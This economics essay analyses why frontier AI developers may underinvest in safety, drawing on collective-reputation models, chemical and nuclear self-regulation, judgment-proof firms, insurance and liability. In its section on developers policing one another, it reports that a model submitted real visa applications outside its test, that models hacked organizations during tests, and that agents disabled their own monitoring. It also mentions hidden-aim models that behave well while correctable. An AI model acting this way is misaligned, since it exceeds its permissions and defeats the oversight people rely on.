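Business customers want a model that works reliably, keeps their data private and does not get them sued. Meeting these demands can also protect other people. If a hospital is legally responsible for its chatbot's bad advice and insists on a more accurate model, its patients benefit too. Security that keeps thieves away from customers' data may also make the model harder to steal.

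How much outsiders benefit depends on who would bear the harm. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the developer can recover half of what its customers gain, it will take the precaution only if at least 60% of the harm would have fallen on those customers. Harm from bad legal advice might meet this test, since the customer that used the model to give the advice would pay much of the cost. Harm from another user's cyberattack on a power company would not, because most customers would lose nothing.

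Protecting outsiders can also mean giving up customers. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that users who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these violations may have harmed nobody, but strict enforcement could be expensive. A large customer may also punish a developer for a restriction that protects other people, as the Pentagon did.

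Customers' interests and the public's can conflict most directly over privacy. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems of Anthropic's Fable model during the slow third quarter, and American companies that host the Chinese model Kimi K3 offer to retain no data. A business has good reasons to want this, since nobody can leak or subpoena records that don't exist. But a developer that keeps no records can't use them to find out who used its model to plan an attack.

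## Does one developer's failure damage them all?

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that another company's mistake could hurt it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry, along with a public backlash and sweeping new rules. A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that such damage is likely, but it has happened in other industries.

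Shared blame gives each developer a reason to watch its rivals. It also means a careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage from its own accident.

### A bad name that outlives the culprits

A collective reputation is what outsiders believe about a whole group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) attributes it to imperfect information about individuals. Buyers consider the group because they cannot see each member's full record, but if they could see none of it, no member would gain by behaving well.

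In a 1993 working paper, Tirole applies the idea to corrupt officials and to workers in a firm, but his model can also describe firms in an industry. Some firms are always careful, some are always careless, and the rest are opportunists, like the strategic developers in the earlier models. Buyers don't know how long a firm has existed, and they sometimes miss its past lapses.

Suppose 15% of firms are always careful, 10% are always careless and 75% are opportunists. Each year 5% of firms leave, and newcomers in the same proportions replace them. If a firm has ever been careless, a buyer has a 50% chance of finding out. The buyer trusts a firm only if it seems more likely than not to be careful. Being trusted is worth 3 a year to a firm, being careless gains it 1 a year, and the discount factor is 0.8.

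With these figures, the industry's reputation can stay good or stay bad. If opportunists are careful, a firm with no known lapses has a 94% chance of being careful. Buyers trust it, and opportunists stay careful to keep that trust. If opportunists are careless, the chance is only 25%. Buyers then trust no firm, so a firm gains nothing from a clean record.

One bad year can move the industry from the good name to the bad one. Suppose every opportunist is careless for one year because the gain is unusually large. These firms then stay careless, since further lapses do them no more harm. Even if all newcomers were careful, buyers would distrust every firm for five years, because too many of the firms with no known lapses would have hidden ones. An opportunist that enters during this time gains about 3.1 from five careless years and loses at most 1.6 from later distrust, so it is careless too.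 Later opportunists face the same distrust and make the same choice, so the industry keeps its bad name even after every firm from the bad year has gone.

A one-year crackdown would not rescue the industry in this example. When it ended, newcomers would still face four years of distrust and would do better by being careless.

The frontier AI industry has only a few developers, so outsiders can judge each one's products separately. But safety is harder to observe than product quality, so outsiders are more likely to judge the safety of the industry as a whole.

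### Who bears the cost of an accident?

Suppose a serious accident at any developer would cost the whole industry L in lost future profit, and that one firm bears a share s of this loss. If the firm can save S a year by skimping on safety, and skimping raises the yearly chance of an accident by Δp, it skimps when

S > Δp·s·L.

Suppose L is $500 billion and S is $2 billion. The disaster rates used earlier were one in 500 years for a careful developer and one in 50 years for a careless one, so Δp is 1.8 percentage points. One firm's carelessness then costs the industry an average of $9 billion a year. The table shows how much of this cost the careless firm bears.

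| | Share of the loss | Firm's own expected loss per year | Does it skimp to save $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five equal firms | 20% | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| A dominant firm | 60% | $5.4 billion | No |
| One of its four smaller rivals | 10% | $0.9 billion | Yes |

If all five equal firms skimp on safety, each saves $2 billion and loses $9 billion, so they would all be better off if they could make one another be careful.

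The dominant firm has a reason to be careful and to help its rivals do the same. Persuading a small rival to stop skimping would cost $1.1 billion a year and save the dominant firm $5.4 billion, so it could profit by giving its safety methods away. But if the saving from skimping grows with a firm's size, as the revenue from an earlier release does, the dominant firm might save $6 billion by skimping and would do so as well.

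The firm at fault usually loses more than the others. If an accident would also destroy the firm's own reputation, and that reputation is worth $50 billion, its expected loss rises by $0.9 billion a year, which is enough to keep one of five equal firms careful. A smaller firm has less to lose and might still skimp on safety.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

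The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution. Companies set their own goals and assessed their own progress, with no outside checks required. Ten years later, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

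*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, allowing for size. Members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the programme may not have made members worse, but there was no sign that it helped them improve.

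Poor performers may have joined to look like everyone else. Larger companies and well-known ones were also more likely to join, which fits the free-rider calculation, because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* likewise finds, from ten years of data on the chemical industry, that firms seem to have joined to support something that helped the whole industry rather than to get benefits reserved for members.

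Responsible Care did help the industry's share prices. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how 735 firms with chemical operations fared in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. The table shows what happened to other firms in the same line of business as the one that had the accident.

| Period | Other firms' loss after an average accident |
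|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The 1.1% loss was about as large as the average loss of the firms at fault over the whole period. Barnett and King found no significant evidence that the later improvement simply reflected fading memories of Bhopal. They suggest that members reassured the public by opening their plants to visitors and responding quickly to accidents. Firms outside the programme benefited as much as members without contributing to it.

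On this evidence, Responsible Care was better at protecting the industry's reputation than at reducing pollution. In the free-rider formula, it reduced the loss L without clearly reducing the chance of an accident, which weakens every firm's reason to be careful. If reassurance cut the loss in the AI example from $500 billion to $150 billion, even the dominant firm would save money by skimping on safety. However, King and Lenox measured routine emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as preventing accidents.

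The industry later made the programme stricter. A 2002 Duke Chronicle article quotes a defender replying that new management rules had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification.

### Why nuclear operators did better

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 reduced the share prices of electric utilities across the United States. Almost thirty years later, Barnett and King wrote that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since the accident. Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee".

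The institute had a threat that the chemical association lacked. If an operator ignored its criticism, the institute could show its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close the plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute took its findings to the commission twice, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case.

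A threat like this can work without being enormous. One of the five equal firms in the example gains $2 billion a year by skimping and expects to lose $1.8 billion. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, a $1 billion penalty would keep it careful. Deterring one of the four smaller rivals would take a $5.5 billion penalty, because it bears less of the industry's loss.

Nuclear operators also had less to gain by skimping on safety. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival, whereas a chemical company or an AI developer might.

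Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but its effect is harder to measure than that of Responsible Care. Every American operator belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and government regulation became stricter at the same time.

A group can also punish a member by expelling it. In Tirole's model of a firm, customers judge the firm by its average quality, and the firm dismisses workers it catches doing poor work. Workers fear dismissal only if the firm's reputation is good enough for it to pay them well. Likewise, expulsion from an industry body deters carelessness only if membership is valuable. Competition law also limits how far rival companies can punish one another, which makes an outside regulator more useful.

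### Can AI developers police one another?

Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. AI developers have had several incidents that could give them such a reputation. In 2026 an Anthropic model was being tested on a practice version of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) links to reports that Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations during tests and that OpenAI's agents had disabled their own monitoring.

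The government responded with demands on the whole industry. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force told all developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Developers have joined three main voluntary arrangements:

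- **The Frontier Model Forum** is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share safety research and information about threats.
- **The White House Accord** dates from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.
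- **The Paris Call**, from November 2026, has the support of six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it promises shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign it.

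The table compares what each can do about a member that skimps on safety.

| | How it could find out | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members assessed themselves | Embarrass the member, or expel it |
| US nuclear institute | Its own inspections | Tell a regulator that could close the plant |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members tell it | Exclude the member, which would cost it little |
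| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Nothing in law, but the government is a major customer |
| Paris Call | Incident alerts and some outside tests | Nothing beyond public criticism |

The Accord comes closest to the nuclear model because auditors could see what customers and rivals cannot. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may be informed but not very independent, and its findings will deter carelessness only if they reach someone willing to act on them. The federal government could fill that role, since its dispute with Anthropic showed how much it can harm a developer.

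Incident reports help less than audits because they depend on the developer to notice a problem and admit it. They also come after the event. Anthropic's model submitted its visa applications in May and August, and the company disclosed them publicly in October.

Developers seem to see the advantage of common rules. In July 2026 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). A developer that could suffer for a rival's accident has good reason to want such standards, even if it doesn't care about safety for its own sake.

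Developers still compete with each other even though they share an interest in the industry's reputation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies moving in opposite directions in early September. OpenAI limited the release of its Astra model, and one of its executives warned that more AI systems would escape human control. Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. That change may have been an improvement in accuracy, but it was also a way to win customers.

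### Developers outside the group

None of the three arrangements includes the leading Chinese developers. Their share of the loss from an American backlash might be small, and they could gain from it if new rules slowed their American rivals. In the formula, s could be close to zero or even negative, so concern for the industry's reputation would give them no reason to be careful. They would still have to consider their customers, their government and their own reputations.

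Outsiders also weaken the group members' incentive to be careful. If there is an even chance that an outsider's accident will ruin the industry's reputation whatever the members do, a member's carelessness puts half as much at risk on average. For one of the five equal firms, the expected loss from skimping on safety falls from $1.8 billion to $0.9 billion a year, so the penalty needed to deter it rises from $1 billion to $5.5 billion.

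A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so expelling the developer from an industry body, or even closing it down, would leave the model in use. Anyone with a copy can also try to remove its safeguards. If such a model helped someone carry out a major attack, the public might blame AI companies in general, including those that never release their models' weights.

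Some outsiders also build on the members' work through distillation, which means training their own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Distillation can pass on a careful developer's abilities without its precautions. Fried reports that some experts suspect it accounts for much of the revenue that Anthropic earns from customers who break its rules.

Careful developers would suffer less if the public treated these outsiders as a separate group. In the chemical industry, accidents did more damage to firms in the same narrow line of business than to other chemical firms. An American hospital might similarly distinguish between a Chinese model that anyone can download and a model that an American company runs under contract, but a legislature drafting a law on "AI" might treat the two alike.

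### When a rival's accident brings in customers

An accident can also help careful developers by sending them the customers of the one that caused it. Suppose five equal developers share a market, and an accident at one of them cuts demand for all five by 10%. If half of that developer's remaining customers then move evenly to the other four, each of the four ends up with about 1% more business than before. They would gain as long as the market shrank by less than about 11%. With two developers and the same rate of switching, the careful one would gain as long as the market shrank by less than a third.

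This kind of substitution makes the careless developer bear more of the loss from its own accident, and it rewards care. But a developer that expected to win customers from a competitor's accident would be less willing to share its safety methods or warn the competitor about a flaw. The alerts promised in the Paris Call therefore depend partly on developers' fear that one developer's accident would hurt them all.

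Most of the studies that Barnett and King cite found that accidents and recalls hurt rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 others fell by an average of 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. After someone poisoned packs of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, makers of non-prescription drugs lost $4.06 billion in value.

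These share prices reflect the net effect, so competitors' average loss may be small even if many customers switched to them. In *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, Lang and Stulz (1992) found that a company's bankruptcy reduced its competitors' value by about 1% on average, but that competitors gained in highly concentrated industries with little debt. Frontier AI is highly concentrated, but a bankruptcy does not frighten the public as an accident would.

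There is little direct evidence from AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). This shows that even a very large customer can spread its work among several developers, but the announcement followed a political dispute, not an accident. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so many other customers could easily spread their work too. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite the incidents of 2026, so we can learn little from those incidents about the effects of a much more serious accident.

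The effect of such an accident would probably depend on what people thought had caused it. If a developer had left its models poorly guarded, customers could move to one with better security. If a model had behaved well in every test and then pursued a hidden aim, customers would have to ask whether other developers' models might do the same. Barnett and King cite research suggesting that even a small accident can cause great alarm when people do not understand the technology and take the accident as a sign of worse to come.

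## Can a limited penalty deter an unlimited harm?

If an accident drove away every customer, investor and employee, a developer would lose everything it is worth. It would lose the same amount whether the accident did $1 trillion of harm or $100 trillion. Even for Anthropic and OpenAI, this limits the deterrent to the companies' value, which investors put at about $1.5 trillion and $1.25 trillion.

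Lawyers call people or firms judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost other people billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on making it safe.

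### How far care falls short

Suppose a firm worth V spends x a year on care, and its yearly chance of causing a disaster is P(x). If the disaster would do harm H, the best level of care for society is the x that minimises

x + P(x)·H.

The firm cannot lose more than V, so it chooses the x that minimises

x + P(x)·min(H, V).

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses this second formula and shows that a firm takes too little care whenever V is less than H.

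Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is P(x) = 0.02·e^(−x/2), where x is the firm's yearly spending on care in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing causes a disaster once in 50 years on average, like the careless developer in earlier examples, and each additional $4.6 billion a year makes disaster ten times less likely. The firm gains by spending more until an extra dollar of care reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. On this curve, that happens when the yearly risk is 2/L, where L is the possible loss in billions of dollars. The table shows the result for a firm worth $1 trillion.

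| Harm | Firm's care per year | Best care per year | Firm's yearly risk | Best yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | $9.2 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $100 trillion | $4.6 billion | $13.8 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |

In the last row, spending another $9.2 billion a year on care would reduce the average yearly harm from $200 billion to $2 billion, but the firm would gain nothing by doing so.

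The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. A $10 trillion harm is therefore in the range of a pandemic that someone might start with an AI model's help. A $100 trillion harm is somewhat less than the world's annual output.

The shortfall depends on how quickly care reduces risk. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, the firm would spend about a third of the best amount for a $10 trillion harm and a tenth for a $100 trillion harm. Its risk would then be about three and ten times too high, rather than ten and a hundred times.

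Shavell also proves that a firm with few enough assets takes no care. On the curve above, this happens to any firm worth less than $100 billion, because the first dollar it spent on care would save it less than a dollar. A developer with a dangerous model is therefore a greater risk if it is small or if its value has collapsed.

The utility's other mistake, building the plant in the first place, also has a counterpart. The $1 trillion firm counts $4.6 billion of care and $2 billion of expected losses, so it will stay in business if it earns more than $6.6 billion a year before these costs. If the harm would be $100 trillion, everyone else bears an expected cost of nearly $200 billion a year. The firm's customers may gain even more than that, but its profit doesn't show whether they do.

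### When nobody is left to punish

If each life is valued at $1 million, far below the roughly $13 million that American regulators use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a harm of $8,000 trillion. On the same curve, the best level of risk for society would be one in 4 million, which would take about $23 billion a year of spending on care, but the firm would still stop at one in 500. Nobody knows whether spending could reduce risk at such a steady rate.

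A developer that caused human extinction would lose its value, but it would lose just as much if a rival caused it, as in the race models. No customer or court would remain to treat the careless developer differently from the careful one, so any punishment would have to come beforehand, in response to tests, leaks or smaller accidents.

The deterrent is even weaker if the developer remains in control after a disaster. A company whose AI system allowed it to ignore courts and governments might harm millions of people without losing any of its value.

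### What firms lose when they harm strangers

These calculations assume that a firm responsible for a large enough harm loses V. To measure how much firms lose in practice, economists take the fall in a company's market value when its misconduct becomes public and subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning lower expected sales and more expensive finance.

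Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott applied this method to corporate fraud in 1993. According to Mirova's summary of *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reputational damage accounts for over 90% of the loss from fraud. Later work found a similar pattern among the 585 firms that American regulators took action against between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. These firms paid an average of $23.5 million in legal penalties and lost an estimated 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations.

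By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties, leaving almost no loss to attribute to reputation. Mirova reports that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines on record for 148. The average loss was 1% of a firm's value or less. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and found that share prices fell by less than before and that the reputational loss was again statistically insignificant.

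Reputational loss seems to depend on who gets hurt. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied British financial firms, whose regulators announce the offence and the fine together, which makes the market's reaction easier to interpret. They found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines when firms had wronged their customers or investors, but no such loss when firms had wronged anyone else. In a VoxEU column, they conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

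Repeated-game models predict this, since a factory that pollutes a river still sells its customers the same steel. Likewise, an AI developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may still sell a model that writes excellent code. But most of these violations were small, and a disaster that horrified the public might drive away a firm's customers even if none of them had been harmed.

### Oil, aircraft and an auditor

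The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and spilling millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Drivers bought about 4% less petrol from BP's American stations in the month after the spill. BP's American-listed shares fell by 55% in a little over two months. They had regained about half of that by the end of the year, which left the company worth about $50 billion less than before the spill. BP recorded a charge of about $41 billion for the spill that year, so legal and clean-up costs explain most of the lasting fall. The comparison is rough because oil prices also moved the shares, but it fits the pattern for pollution.

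Boeing's 737 MAX harmed the company's own customers and their passengers. In October 2018 one of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares dropped but reached a record high by the following March. Then a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. By the end of 2019 Boeing's shares had lost 23%, while the American market had gained about 18%. The fall was worth about $55 billion, roughly three times Boeing's own estimate of the direct costs, so investors apparently also expected the company to lose future business.

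Boeing's shares had not recovered by the end of 2024, when they still cost less than half as much as before the second crash, although the pandemic and later manufacturing faults explain much of the difference. Boeing was fortunate that airlines had only one other large supplier. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200.

Neither company came close to losing everything. Suppose a developer expected a disaster to cost it a quarter of its value, roughly the share Boeing's disaster cost it in 2019. On the curve above, a firm worth $1 trillion would spend only $1.8 billion a year on care, and its yearly risk of disaster would be one in 125, even if the harm were no greater than the firm's value.

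The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost everything after its client Enron collapsed. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left so quickly that it stopped auditing public companies within months. Auditors sell little except trust, and Andersen's clients could choose among four large rivals. AI customers can also switch suppliers, but they mostly pay for what a model can do, which a disaster might not change.

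### How investors have reacted to AI incidents

In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that got a fact about a space telescope wrong. The error harmed nobody, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors feared that Google was falling behind its rivals. The shares recovered within three months.

By contrast, Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of books and in September 2025 agreed to pay their authors $1.5 billion. The authors were third parties, and a lawsuit made the company pay. In the same month it raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, more than a hundred times the settlement. In early January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were making sexualised pictures of real women and children, and several governments protested. That same week xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.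 Investors had probably agreed to the terms earlier, but they did not publicly withdraw.

Studies of larger samples weakly support this ranking of concerns. Across 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, share prices fell, and they fell more when systems were inaccurate than when they were unsafe. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term loss of 21%, but in only five companies, where other bad news could easily account for much of the fall. Such estimates also depend on statistical method, since the losses usually found after cyberattacks are on average no longer statistically significant once researchers correct for several biases.

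The self-driving taxi company Cruise shows that harming a stranger can be ruinous if a regulator gets involved. In San Francisco in October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business after investing more than $10 billion.

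### An uninsurable harm

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in Nolan). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

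Much smaller sums have already been a problem. Semafor reports that Anthropic had to pay part of the authors' settlement from its own funds. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the company has also given some unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Even an unlimited indemnity can pay out no more than the company is worth.

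Insurers are withdrawing coverage for ordinary AI risks. By April 2026, state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

A prospectus is meant to list what could cost shareholders money, which corresponds to min(H, V) in the firm's formula. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" that would cover the harm to everyone else.

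### Do the people in charge have more to lose?

A company can lose no more than its value, but its owners and staff could also lose their lives. If they were nearly certain that their next model would kill everyone, they would surely stop, whatever their rivals did. At lower risks, this motive adds little. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and values each of their lives at $13 million. That adds $65 billion to the $1 trillion at stake, which lowers the yearly risk it would accept from one in 500 to about one in 530. A 40-year-old American already faces roughly a one-in-500 chance of dying each year.

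They may also expect to gain a lot personally if AI cures diseases or makes them rich, or they may believe that a rival would run a greater risk in their place. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers the whole industry rather than Anthropic's models alone, but he has not stopped building them.

A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has another reason to want caution, because an AI disaster that did $10 trillion of damage would lower the value of most of its holdings. It should therefore want a developer to take more care than the developer's own value justifies. But Anthropic's founders control most of the votes on general matters, and a large part of their wealth is probably in Anthropic.

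### Will small failures come first?

The limit on punishment matters less if small failures warn people before a large one. Each small failure does less harm than the firm is worth, so a court or regulator could set a penalty larger than that harm to make up for the penalty it could not collect after a catastrophe.

Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to others and cost the developer its $1 trillion value, which leaves $9 trillion unpaid. If the same carelessness causes 100 small failures for every disaster, a penalty of $90 billion for each small failure would restore the full incentive to be careful. If it causes 1,000, a penalty of $9 billion would be enough. If it causes ten, the penalty would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the developer has.

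AI has produced plenty of small failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, most drawn from news reports. But these incidents range from errors by ordinary software to deliberate misuse, and nobody knows which of them have causes that could also lead to a catastrophe. Large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

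People can fail to act on even a very clear warning. After the crash in Indonesia killed 189 people, Boeing and the American regulator kept the MAX flying until the second crash. Some dangers also come without warning. A model with hidden aims might behave well for as long as people could still correct it, in which case the first visible failure would be the catastrophe.

### Isn't a trillion dollars enough?

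A trillion dollars would have covered the harm from nearly every industrial accident in history. BP's total bill for the Deepwater Horizon spill was about $65 billion, so the owners of a trillion-dollar company could pay for 15 such spills. In the example, having $1 trillion at stake makes the developer ten times safer than a firm that takes no care.

Losing its entire value would be too small a penalty for a developer only when compared with the harms that developers themselves describe. That figure also overstates what a developer expects to lose, since BP and Boeing kept much of their value after their accidents. A developer's value tends to rise as its models become more capable, but so does the damage the models could do. If both double, the firm still bears the same fraction of the harm.

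### What the law can add

Liability makes a firm pay for harm to strangers, which reputation largely fails to do, but it cannot make a firm pay more than it has. Liability works better under a negligence rule, which lets the firm escape liability by taking adequate care. In the example, taking less than adequate care costs the firm $6.6 billion a year in care and expected damages. If liability is its only incentive, the firm will choose adequate care whenever that costs less than $6.6 billion, as it does for harms of up to $2.7 trillion. But to apply the rule, a court would have to know what adequate care is.

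Courts could also hold a developer's large investors or cloud suppliers liable. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that they have assets to lose and can control the firm. Prison deters executives whatever their company is worth, but it is expensive for society, and prosecutors would have to prove a crime.

Firms will not voluntarily insure against harm beyond their own value. A firm worth $1 trillion that insured against a $10 trillion loss would spend nine-tenths of its premium on damages it could never have paid. A law could require the insurance, but its effect depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can, and they charge careless firms more, each extra dollar of cover gives the firm more reason to be careful. Shavell shows that if they can't, compulsory full cover removes the incentive, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium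 is the same however careful the firm is.

The table applies these measures to a $10 trillion harm and the $1 trillion firm. It assumes that insurers can observe care.

| Measure | Care per year | Yearly risk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm loses a quarter of its value | $1.8 billion | 1 in 125 | Most of the harm |
| Liability up to the firm's full value | $4.6 billion | 1 in 500 | $9 trillion of harm |
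| The same, plus $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $4.8 billion | 1 in 550 | $8.9 trillion of harm |
| Liability shared with partners that have $9 trillion | $9.2 billion | 1 in 5,000 | Partners may have no control over the firm |
| A licence that requires the best level of care | $9.2 billion | 1 in 5,000 | The regulator must know what to require |

Insurance adds little in the table because insurers, too, can pay only what they have. Its larger benefit may come from inspections and research. A LawAI blog post compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole street takes into account that fireproofing one house protects the neighbours, a benefit the homeowner ignores. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore proposes that the law require the few largest developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned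 by its members. It would also forbid developers to insure themselves through companies they own. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might gain from such a law, and accepts that insurance can also make firms less careful.

A licence requires care before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on how much the developer could lose. Anthropic says in its prospectus that delaying a model for more safety tests could weaken its competitive position. A licence would ease that pressure because rivals would have to do the tests too. Shavell points out that such rules are only as good as the regulator's ability to write them, and that a firm that obeys them still pays nothing for the remaining risk. Hidden misalignment makes adequate rules very hard to write, because even developers don't yet know which precautions would be enough.
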